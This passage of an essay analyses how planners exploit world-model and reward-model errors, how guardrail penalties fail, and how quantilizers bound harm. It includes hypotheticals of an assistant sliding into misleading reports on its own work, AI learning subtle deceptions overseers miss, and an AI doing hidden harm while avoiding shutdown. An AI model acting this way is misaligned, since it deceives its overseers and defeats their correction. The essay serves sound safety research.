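| MPPI on Cube | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| CEM on Cube | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| CEM on Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |

The other six lost at most 8%. With DINO-WM, CEM lost none of the 46 problems it solved on PushT or the 50 it solved on PointMaze. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that CEM's failures on PushT were mostly search failures.

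The percentages in the table overstate the harm done by continuing to search. CEM solved 122 of the Wall problems at some iteration, but never more than about 83 at the same iteration, so no single stopping point would have kept all 122. The drop in success rate from 56% to 39%, or about 25 problems, is a better measure of the harm.

### Why the model doesn't notice

One possible remedy is to detect adversarial plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tested several scores by measuring how often each ranked a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score computed from the model's predictions was right 56% of the time on Wall and 63% on Cube.

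These scores measure how unusual a prediction is, but the planner has selected plans whose predicted result looks like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

The actions themselves were a slightly better sign of a bad plan on Wall, where some were larger than any in the training data. Restricting every action to the training range raised success from 39% to 52% there, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range. The failing plans mostly consisted of ordinary actions in a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

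Much of the trouble on Wall came from wrong position labels. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true distance, and CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on its validation data looked normal.

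Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success to 82% and cut the share of solved problems it lost from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction, not the extra training. Wall is therefore an unusually severe case, and its figures shouldn't be taken as typical of world models.

### The round-trip check

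A plan contains actions, and the world model predicts the states they lead to. Tian and colleagues check whether the two agree. They train a small network to work backwards from two successive states to the actions that connect them. If the plan contains a large movement but the predicted states are only a small movement apart, the network returns smaller actions than the planned ones. The planner then minimises

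predicted cost + λ × mismatch

where λ is a weight that the planner rescales at each iteration.

Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1, while an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the good plan. With λ below 0.5, the adversarial plan has the lower total and is chosen instead. The check can therefore work without identifying any plan as adversarial, as long as bad plans have a sufficiently larger mismatch than good ones.

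These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, moving left then right ends in the same place as moving right then left. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a version that estimated each action did no better than guessing their average.

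The check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. The table gives CEM's success rates without and with it:

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 plans, 30 iterations | 39% → 76% | 64% → 79% | 77% → 81% |
| 900 plans, 30 iterations | 45% → 78% | 59% → 78% | 76% → 85% |
| 300 plans, 60 iterations | 28% → 65% | 64% → 82% | 75% → 80% |

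The researchers also compared the true and predicted costs of 50 candidates within an iteration on Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did by iteration 20. This share plays the role of h² in the earlier calculation, so as CEM concentrated on the plans that looked best, it selected increasingly on prediction error. With the check, the share was still 80% at iteration 20.

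Even with the check in place, doubling the iterations on Wall lowered success from 76% to 65%. A longer search may also find plans that satisfy both the world model and the second network. Where CEM and MPPI already worked well, the check did not significantly improve success and may have reduced it. On PushT with JEPA-WM, for example, success fell from 67% to 52%.

Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how many solved problems a planner loses. This requires running its plans on about 50 problems, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable where a failed plan does damage.

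These failures may not show up in published results because agents usually replan. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and then lets the agent plan again. Under that procedure, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it, although its first plan succeeded only 54% of the time.

### How descent leaves the training data

Gradient descent can also exploit a model's errors. Write the learned energy as

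E(y) = c(y) + e(y)

where c is the true cost of plan y and e is the network's error. The gradient of E is the gradient of c plus the gradient of e, so each step reduces some mixture of the two. Near a good plan the true cost is almost flat, and the error can then determine the direction.

Suppose the true cost of a plan x is x² and the learned energy is x² − x, so its error is −x. The learned energy has its minimum at x = 0.5, where the true cost is 0.25. Descent from x = −2 in small steps passes the best plan, x = 0, and continues to 0.5, so the true cost falls from 4 to 0 and then rises to 0.25. Descent from x = 2 also ends at 0.5, but its true cost falls all the way. Stopping early near x = 0 would therefore improve the result of the first run, while stopping the second run early would leave it with a higher true cost.

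*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes how such errors arise. A world model learns to predict the next state from recordings of expert behaviour. The planner starts from random actions and changes them only to get closer to the goal, so it can move into situations that the recordings don't cover. A small error in one prediction then carries into the next. On PushT, DINO-WM's predictions were less accurate for the planner's action sequences than for the experts'.

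One remedy is to run the planner's own plans in a simulator and retrain the model on the results. On PushT, this made the model's predictions as accurate for the planner's action sequences as for the experts', but the success rate with replanning stayed at 76%, so better predictions were not enough to raise it. Success also stayed the same on Wall, at 80%, but rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze.

We would expect the gain on PointMaze if model errors had been causing the planner to choose worse plans. But each figure comes from only 50 attempts, and without replanning the same retraining lowered CEM's success there from 90% to 62%. Retraining can correct some errors and introduce others, and the planner will still search the new model for plans with low predicted cost.

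The paper's other method, training on small worst-case changes to the expert data, worked better for gradient-based planning and didn't need a simulator. It also raised success from 42% to 76% on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target.

### A second opinion

A system can also use one network to guide its search and another to choose among the results. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model that generates images without being told what to show. To get images of a particular class, they followed the gradient of an image classifier and kept the candidate with the best classifier score. When the same classifier does both jobs, an image that scores well because of the classifier's errors can also be selected, so they tried using a second classifier for the selection. They evaluated the results with a third classifier that was not used in the search.

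| Candidates | One classifier | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

Four candidates with two classifiers did slightly better than eight with one. The experiment covered only two classes, with 256 images of each. The method depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. About half the images still failed the third classifier's test.

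### Earlier evidence from language models

Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that a machine translation model's most probable output was often empty, an early example of a better search giving a worse result. A translation model multiplies the probabilities of the words in a sentence, so long sentences get low probabilities. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 70%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.08%. The empty translation needs only one step, ending the sentence immediately, so it is more probable than the good translation if the model gives that step a probability of 0.1%.

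The usual approximate search builds a translation word by word. It normally drops the empty translation at the first step, because that translation's probability of 0.1% is much lower than the probability of a likely first word. Users got sensible translations because the search missed the empty translation, to which the model had wrongly given the highest probability.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation of reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used one large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly with a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change in that score roughly followed

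d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unselected answers, and α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and the whole gain disappears at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Over-optimisation by best-of-n can therefore set in slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

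Later theory suggests that extra samples need not be harmful. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can do well with the right number of samples, N, but over-optimises when N is too large. They also gave a method that uses the samples more cautiously, with a guarantee that does not get worse as N grows.

### Does weaker search avoid the problem?

The translation example and the Wall task give some support to the idea that a weaker search is safer. Stopping CEM early on Wall raised its success rate from 39% to 56%. But a full search reached 76% with the round-trip check and 82% with the corrected model. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point using separate problems whose true outcomes they could observe, and on TwoRoom it brought no improvement.

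An agent can also exploit a model's errors long before it can find the global minimum. On Wall, CEM's success began to fall when it had sampled only 3,300 plans.

Local search can be especially good at finding errors. People usually make adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network, by following the network's gradient from an ordinary input. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in a single step, moving every input number up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the network's error. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* uses this method to find the worst-case changes for its training.

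An example shows why gradient descent exploits errors in the predicted cost so efficiently. Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, and a small change to any of them leaves the true cost unchanged but raises or lowers the predicted cost by one unit, depending on the direction of the change. The gradient gives the right direction for all 50 at once, so one step lowers the predicted cost by 50 units. Choosing the directions at random typically changes it by about 7 units, and the best of a thousand random choices lowers it by about 23. Finding the best combination by chance would take about 2⁵⁰ attempts.

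Staying close to ordinary behaviour offers some protection, because the network is usually more accurate there. But this requires limiting how far the search can go, which local descent doesn't do unless a designer adds a limit. Even a limit isn't always enough, since an adversarial change to an image can mislead a network while being too small for a person to notice.

On PointMaze, without replanning, the gradient-based planner succeeded 24% of the time with DINO-WM, while CEM, which searches less locally, succeeded 90% of the time with the same model. These figures don't show how many failures came from plans that exploited the model's errors and how many came from plans that got stuck.

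## Safety rules written as energy terms

A designer who wants an energy-minimising planner to avoid certain actions can add a term that raises the energy of those actions. Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher, bases much of his case for safe AI on this idea.

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent with a world model and a cost module. One part of that module, the intrinsic cost, scores the agent's present state and the states the world model predicts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that raise it. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and the agent can't change it by learning.

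LeCun now calls this design objective-driven AI. In the slides of a talk (LeCun, 2023), the job of the module that chooses actions is to "find optimal action sequences". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun promises systems that are "steerable and safe". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction, and compares the problem to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

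A Chinese-language report on a 2026 interview, 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, describes the safety mechanism in two ways that amount to different mechanisms. In the first description, the agent simulates possible action sequences, discards those that violate a safety constraint, and picks the best of the rest. In the second description, the constraints are part of the objective, so the system cannot violate them by construction. An agent that discards every violating plan obeys the rule however badly it searches, provided its predictions are right. But an agent that adds a penalty for violations obeys only if its search finds a plan without that penalty.

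LeCun concedes in the same interview that the cost function may be badly designed and the world model inaccurate, but says engineers can debug and verify such failures. The report of the interview doesn't mention the search stopping at a bad minimum. Yet in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says the pioneers of AI failed to realise that "the search problem is intractable most of the time".

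### A guardrail with no slope

Suppose a robot must put a hot tray as close as possible to position 2 on a table, but a cat is asleep between positions 1 and 3. The task cost is (x − 2)², and the designer adds a guardrail cost of 10 wherever x is strictly between 1 and 3. The lowest total cost is 1, at x = 1 or x = 3. An ideal global optimiser always chooses one of these two positions, so it never hurts the cat.

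Descent from x = 1.5 moves the wrong way. The guardrail term is constant inside the zone, so it adds nothing to the slope, which is 2(x − 2), or −1 at the start. The candidate moves right and stops at x = 2, in the middle of the cat. Its total energy falls at every step, from 10.25 to 10.

From x = 0, the result depends on whether the searcher rejects steps that raise the total energy. If it does, small steps take the candidate to the edge at x = 1, where it stops with a total of 1. The plain descent rule doesn't compare energies, so it can cross the edge. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the candidate from 0 to 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and then 1.18. The last step raises the energy from 1.05 to 10.67, and the candidate continues to x = 2.

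Adding noise doesn't help by itself. At a temperature of 1, Langevin dynamics with very small steps spends about 84% of its time inside the zone, exactly as it would without a guardrail. The version that tests each proposed step by comparing energies spends about 0.02% of its time there.

Restarts help if there are few rules. Suppose the searcher rejects steps that raise the energy and starts at random between 0 and 4. Half the runs begin inside the zone and stay there, but the chance that five runs all do so is only 3%. With fifty independent positions and a cat at each, a typical run breaks 25 rules, and the best of a thousand runs still breaks about 14.

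A yes-or-no rule is naturally written as an energy term with two values. Dai and Du use 0 where a requirement holds and a large constant C elsewhere. The sum of two such terms is 0 only where both requirements hold. This defines the permitted answers correctly, but the energy is flat except where it jumps between values, so descent has no slope to follow towards those answers.

The slides by LeCun specify that all the cost modules are differentiable, which means that they have a slope at every point. This isn't enough, because the slope can be tiny. If the designer rounds off the guardrail's edges by replacing the sudden jump with

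10 / (1 + exp(−(1 − |x − 2|)/0.05))

the cost changes smoothly at both edges. At x = 1.5, though, the task's pull towards the cat is still about 110 times as strong as the guardrail's push away from it. Any start between about 1.25 and 2.75 ends at x = 2.

### Penalties that slope outward

The designer can instead make the penalty highest in the middle of the zone, so that descent leads out of it. Take a penalty of k(1 − |x − 2|) inside the zone and zero outside. With k = 10, small steps from 1.5 lead left to the edge. The penalty's slope, k, has to be greater than the task cost's slope at the edge, which is 2. With k = 1, the total is lowest at 1.5 and 2.5, so even an ideal global optimiser puts the tray on the cat.

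A common alternative is to square the depth inside the zone, which gives k(1 − |x − 2|)². The slope of this penalty falls to zero at the edge, so the task cost always outweighs it there and the search stops slightly inside the zone. The search stops at x = 1.09 with k = 10 and at x = 1.01 with k = 100, but with the larger k, descent is unstable unless the step size is below about 0.01. A safety margin works better. If k is 10 and the designer extends the penalised zone by 0.1 on each side, the search stops exactly at the real edge.

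Zhang and colleagues' maze planner used a squared penalty of this kind for points inside walls, but it still needed global search to succeed reliably. GRASP also replaces a rule with a penalty, in this case for disagreeing with the world model's predictions. It almost always failed unless it periodically returned to plans that follow those predictions exactly. Small leftover violations may explain part of this, although the returns also help to make up for the gradient that GRASP leaves out.

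When there are several rules, the outward slopes of their penalties can cancel. Suppose one cat occupies positions 1 to 3 and another 2 to 4, and each has a penalty that rises steadily from zero at the edges to 10 in the middle. Between 2 and 3, the first penalty falls as fast as the second rises, so their sum is flat. If the robot's target is 2.5, descent from anywhere between 2 and 3 ends at the target and breaks both rules.

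The designer also has to know which direction leads out of the region the rule forbids. This is obvious when the region is an area on a table. For a rule such as "nobody gets hurt", applied to a plan described by a hundred numbers, measuring the distance to the nearest harmless plan may be as hard as finding a harmless plan.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint can't be traded off against other terms in the energy function. One way to impose it is projection, which moves the candidate to the nearest permitted point after every step. From 1.5, the first step leads to 1.6, and projection moves the candidate to 1, as it does after each later step into the zone. The searcher may still end up at the worse of the two edges, which is less convenient for the robot but doesn't disturb the cat.

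Projection is easy when the rule limits the actions themselves, as a cap on a motor's speed does, but hard when it limits their consequences, because the permitted plans can then form a region of any shape. If the rules are as hard to satisfy together as the clauses of a 3-SAT problem, finding even one permitted plan may take exponential time.

Sampling planners can handle constraints without weights or projection. In 2020 Zuxin Liu, Ding Zhao and others published a version of the cross-entropy method that ranks plans by reward only if they satisfy the constraints. When too few plans do, it keeps those with the smallest predicted violations. In simulated robot tasks it caused far fewer violations than the baselines, but some baselines did no planning at run time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Such a planner can still fail to find a plan that satisfies the constraints,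 and then something else has to decide what the robot does.

### Checking the finished plan

The designer can leave the search unchanged and test its result. If descent ends at x = 2, separate code detects that x is in the forbidden range between 1 and 3 and blocks the plan. This simple check works whether the search was good or bad. It has to test the rule itself, because a limit on total energy could let a violation through if the task's energy term happened to be low.

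Bad search still matters if the check is imperfect, as it can be when a network does the checking. Suppose the check passes every permitted plan and misses 1% of violations. If 1% of the planner's proposals break the rule, so will about one in 10,000 of the plans that pass, but if 99% of its proposals break the rule, so will about half of the plans that pass. In the second case, an agent that tries again after each refusal will often carry out a harmful plan.

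The agent also needs something safe to do after a refusal. Standing still is usually safe for a robot in a kitchen, but not for a car in a motorway lane. Repeating the last command, as controllers often do when their optimiser fails, can be worse. It is better to keep a tested emergency plan ready, such as braking and pulling over. Before each action, the controller checks that a safe emergency plan will still exist afterwards. If it can't confirm this, it carries out the emergency plan it already has. As long as the predictions hold, the car has a safe way to stop even if every new search fails.

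Engineers can also place barriers outside the agent. One example is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, whatever the program is trying to minimise. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents with rogue AI agents. LeCun's diagnosis supports barriers and checks more than it supports guardrail costs.

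### Byrnes's criticism

The best-known detailed criticism of LeCun's design concerns the cost rather than the search. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that LeCun's 2022 paper only sketches what the intrinsic cost should contain. For example, LeCun's paper suggests that the agent should have low energy when it perceives joy in nearby humans.

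Byrnes describes how someone might build this. People label video frames for signs such as joy, praise and pain, and a network learns to predict the labels. The designers then freeze the network inside the cost module. An agent could score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find images that the network wrongly scores highly. Freezing the network keeps it from drifting, but it also means that these mistakes don't get corrected.

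He identifies a second weak point in the critic, the trainable part of the cost module, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Suppose the agent plans ten seconds ahead and its action causes harm after a minute. The hard-wired rule never scores the harmful state because it lies beyond the planning horizon, so only the critic's learned estimate can count against the plan. That estimate may be wrong for plans unlike anything in the critic's training.

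Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess at details because the paper gives so few. He has no experiment showing how likely these failures are, but he doesn't need one to show that the paper gives no good reason to expect a safe cost function. He describes designing one as an open technical problem that may have a solution.

Byrnes worries about an agent that searches well enough to find the errors in its cost function. In the cat example, the cost function is correct, but the agent is dangerous because it searches too poorly to obey it.

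### When the local searcher is less safe

Changing the size of the guardrail penalty can reverse which agent is safer. Both descent runs below take small steps and reject any step that raises the total energy.

| Guardrail cost | Ideal global optimiser | Descent from 1.5 | Descent from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stops at an edge | hits the cat | stops at an edge |
| 0.5 | hits the cat | hits the cat | stops at an edge |

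If the guardrail cost is 0.5, the total at x = 2 is only 0.5, lower than the 1 at the edges, so the ideal global optimiser breaks the rule. Descent from 0 doesn't, because the first small step into the zone would raise its energy. The global optimiser also breaks the rule if the guardrail cost stays at 10 and someone multiplies the task cost by 20. This is a practical danger in LeCun's design because, in the passages Byrnes quotes, another module, the configurator, can modulate the intrinsic cost for different situations.

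With the same objective, a local searcher is therefore less safe than a global one if the energy describes the rule correctly, the penalty is high enough that the best plan obeys the rule, and the local search can start in or enter a forbidden region and get stuck there. Under these conditions, more search makes the agent safer. If the penalty is too low or the energy misdescribes the rule, the global searcher reliably finds the violation, while the local one may never reach it. A reliable check with a safe default removes this difference for any rule it covers. The robot with the poorer search then avoids harming the cat as often as the other robot does, but it delivers fewer trays.

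## The argument that local search is safer

In the guardrail examples, the local searcher was the more dangerous one when the energy function described the rule correctly. Designers rarely get an objective exactly right, and for an imperfect objective some writers on AI safety expect local search to be safer. Their argument has four steps:

1. An imperfect objective has its worst outcomes at its extreme optima.
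2. Those optima are rare, narrow or far from ordinary behaviour.
3. Local descent from an ordinary starting point ends in a wide basin nearby.
4. A local searcher therefore avoids harmful outcomes that an ideal global optimiser would choose.

One of the best statements of the argument comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, had asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. He imagined an AI system that designs a rocket to win the approval of an accurate model of a human. A design might win approval because the rocket would fly, or because the design spells out a message that manipulates whoever looks at it.

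One reply compared local search to water running downhill in the United States. Water from a random place is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains into the river. The writer expected working rockets to have wide basins, since small improvements to many almost-working designs lead to them, whereas a small change to the manipulative rocket would spoil its message.

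In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer titotal applies a similar idea to training, which adjusts an AI step by step and keeps what works. An AI may earn extra reward by doing a little hidden harm, but one that harms people openly gets shut down. Titotal uses the term "deletion valley" for the range between small secret misdeeds and taking over the world, where every strategy fails. An AI that changes in small steps is unlikely to cross it. Titotal assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard.

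This version of the argument concerns the search over a network's weights, where the AI is penalised for each failed attempt. A run-time planner only has to predict the results of its plans, so it can skip deletion valley without penalty if a restart or a learned proposal lands on the other side.

### Are the worst outcomes at the extremes?

*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* defends the first premise with the example of an AI whose goal is to keep a glass full of water. The best way to maximise the probability that the glass stays full might be to take over the galaxy and build a giant structure to protect it. Limiting the goal to five minutes may not help, because the AI could destroy everything nearby that might interfere.

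A reader replied that finding the maximum of a function can be very hard. The essay's author agreed and restated the risk, saying that an AI is dangerous if it can find bad strategies that score highly, and that these may be far from the global maximum. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it weakens the case for local search, because an agent could cause harm without getting close to the maximum. Similarly, CEM's plans on the Wall task got worse early in its search.

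Some objectives don't have their worst outcomes at the extremes. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the score as the true value plus an independent error, and finds that how hard one should optimise depends on how common very large errors are. One can optimise at full strength if they are very rare, but shouldn't optimise too hard if they are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" error).

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this for best-of-N selection. Suppose half of all plans are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The table gives the probability that a plan with a certain score is good, for three kinds of error:

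| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | about 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

As N grows, best-of-N selects plans with higher and higher scores. With normal errors, those plans are almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, a higher score stops being informative, and with Cauchy errors the agent eventually does no better than choosing at random.

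Choosing the plan with the highest score can do worse than choosing at random if bad plans have noisier scores than good ones. Suppose good and bad plans are equally common, good plans have a true value of 1 and bad plans 0, and the errors in their scores are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. A plan with a score of 5 then has only a 1.5% chance of being good.

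Gui and colleagues also tested 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using up to 32 answers per question. Sampling more answers rarely made the results worse, and did so only on tasks that involved writing code. The first premise therefore holds for only some objectives. Where it is false, the ideal global optimiser is the better choice, and a local searcher's weakness only makes it less useful.

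### Narrow targets and wide basins

The words "rare", "narrow" and "far" in the second premise describe properties that protect against different kinds of search. Random sampling seldom finds a rare outcome, but descent can reach it from anywhere in its basin, and even a tiny target may have an enormous basin if it lies at the bottom of a funnel. Distance protects only against short searches. Protection against descent requires the harmful optimum to have a small basin.

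The rocket with a message probably has one, but manipulation often comes in degrees. Suppose an assistant is planning a report on its own work, and its energy function rewards the reader's approval. It can describe the results a little more favourably, then leave out one failed test, then another. If each change raises the predicted approval, local search can move from an honest report to a misleading one in small steps.

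The post on deletion valley accepts that small hidden harms can help a system achieve its objective, as when a video site's algorithm increases viewing time by pushing people towards extremism. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that if overseers catch obvious deceptions during training but miss subtle ones, they penalise the obvious ones and reward the subtle ones, so an AI may learn which deceptions work. These arguments make it unsafe to assume that deceptive plans are narrow targets, though they don't show that every such plan has a wide basin.

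Garrabrant himself suspected that local search might be worse than random sampling, because adversarial examples are easy to find by following gradients. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested this with small neural networks. One network computed the "true" utility of a point, given as ten numbers, and a second, the proxy, learned to imitate it from 50 examples. They drew a million random points, then took 50 gradient steps from each to raise its proxy score. They compared random and improved points that had almost the same proxy score.

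The improved points had lower true utility. This is evidence against the argument for local search, since the agent did worse when it reached a given score through small steps than when it found that score by chance. But the result reversed when the proxy was trained to match the slopes of the true utility instead of its values. Descent follows slopes, and a network can have misleading slopes even if it predicts values well.

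The experiment was informal and the networks were tiny, so it can't show which result to expect from a real planner. It also compared points with equal scores, but for the same amount of computation, gradient steps usually reach better scores than random sampling, and so have more opportunity to exploit errors.

### Ordinary starts and larger budgets

The third premise can be true of a system when engineers test it and false a year later, if the system has been given more restarts by then. Suppose a single descent from a random starting point has a 1% chance of ending in Death Valley. An agent that descends from 100 random points and keeps the lowest result has a 63% chance of ending there, even though it still uses only local descent.

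Learned starting points can have the same effect without any restarts at run time. Suppose designers use expert iteration to train a network to propose starting points, using the results of those 100-restart searches. If the network imitates those results accurately, 63% of the agent's ordinary starting points will be in the bad basin, so a single descent will end in Death Valley as often as the full search did.

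A longer planning horizon can also let an agent plan past a barrier that used to trap it. To rely on the third premise, designers would have to fix the horizon, the number of restarts, the noise and the source of the starting points, and recheck the basins whenever they retrain the network. Commercial pressure discourages this, because changing these settings or retraining the network can also make a planner more useful.

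### Agents that search for their evaluator's mistakes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against building agents that search for the plan their evaluator rates most highly. He imagines a mother who can choose whether her son wants to work hard or wants her to judge that he is working hard. At first, the boy would behave the same either way. But as he became cleverer, a boy who wanted her approval would look for anything that raised her rating, including flaws in her judgement, and may eventually find an argument that persuades her to give him top marks when he has done no work. A boy who wanted to work hard would have no reason to look for such an argument, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

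Turner thinks a better evaluator won't fix the first design, since it would have to rate every possible plan correctly. He expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid searching through every plan. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that such a search will turn up bad plans that it rates too highly, and that following them will produce fewer diamonds. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself.

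An agent that descends a learned energy has the same aim as the first boy, so the example does not show that local search is safer. Each step follows the slope of the energy, even where the learned energy is wrong. Turner's sketch of a safer agent is also a local search. It starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from a learned model and adopts the first that improves the prediction. Since both agents search locally, any extra safety has to come from the model that generates the changes and from the agent's ability to judge where its own thinking will lead.

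One reader objected that safety shouldn't require giving up the search for the best plan, because a developer whose AI does search will beat one whose AI doesn't in a fair contest. Turner replied that searching all plans wastes computation, because the agent must also defend itself against the misleading ones it finds. Titotal makes a similar point about customers, using the example of two AIs asked for the best colour for a shop front. One recommends light green after a few days, while the other spends a year finding a shade that is 2% more appealing.

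These replies are convincing against exhaustive search, which is infeasible anyway. They are less convincing against moderate increases in the amount of search, which did help planners when the scores were accurate. The same reader pointed out that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would encounter many more dangerous ideas. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and said the point had raised his estimate of how common these ideas are.

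### A weak searcher can use a strong one

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also challenges the argument, claiming that danger comes from highly optimised output, whatever kind of system produced it. The essay imagines a language model with no goals, no memory between answers, and the equivalent of roughly ten seconds of human thought for each answer. A user asks for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

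In the story, the user decides not to run the program. According to the essay, if the user had run it, the program might have crashed or placed some unwanted orders, or copies of the model might have kept improving the program around them until it became a powerful optimiser. No copy would have thought for longer than before. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model.

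The later steps of this story are speculative, but the first is ordinary, because people use optimisation software every day. A planner that chooses among short programs could easily reach the plan "run the best available solver and do what it recommends". This plan is simple, close to normal behaviour and likely to have a low predicted cost, so it may lie in the kind of wide, nearby basin that the third premise describes. Yet it leads to an optimum that the planner could not have found by itself.

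A designer who relies on weak search therefore has to control which tools the agent can use, as well as how it chooses its own actions.

### Quantilizers

An agent that fails to find a harmful plan because its search got stuck is safe by accident, and more computation may remove the protection. Designers can instead build in a limit that doesn't depend on poor search. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

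A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%.

The actions it keeps become up to 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others get a probability of zero. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and h(a) is the harm the action causes, which is never negative, then

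Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a).

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent sampled from the trusted distribution. Suppose people carrying trays break a glass on one trip in 10,000. A robot that imitates them with q = 0.1 breaks one on at most one trip in 1,000, and with q = 0.01 on at most one in 100. The limit holds even if the utility function wrongly ranks the glass-breaking trips highest, and it stays the same if the agent gets better at searching.

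Lowering q further, to 0.0001, removes the protection, and the robot could break a glass on every trip. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

Quantilizers are also weak when decisions are repeated. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

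Delegation to a powerful optimiser is less of a problem for a quantilizer than for a local searcher. If people rarely delegate in this way, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either, because it is at most 1/q times as likely to delegate as they are. This limit no longer helps once people routinely delegate to such optimisers.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if actions can be much worse than the utility function indicates, but not much better. If they can also be much better, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might stop taking common actions that have large hidden benefits. *When to use quantilization* considers this a realistic worry for an AI that acts freely in the world, and leaves open whether more limited tasks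 meet the conditions for quantilizing.

Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and reward-maximising agents on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The learned quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them. Forethought, a research organisation, says in a reply to a reader of its newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

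### Why local descent has no such bound

Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound, with N in place of 1/q. The agent can choose an action only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of this is at most N times the action's probability in a single sample. So if the agent draws its samples from a trusted distribution and doesn't change them, expected harm rises by a factor of at most N.

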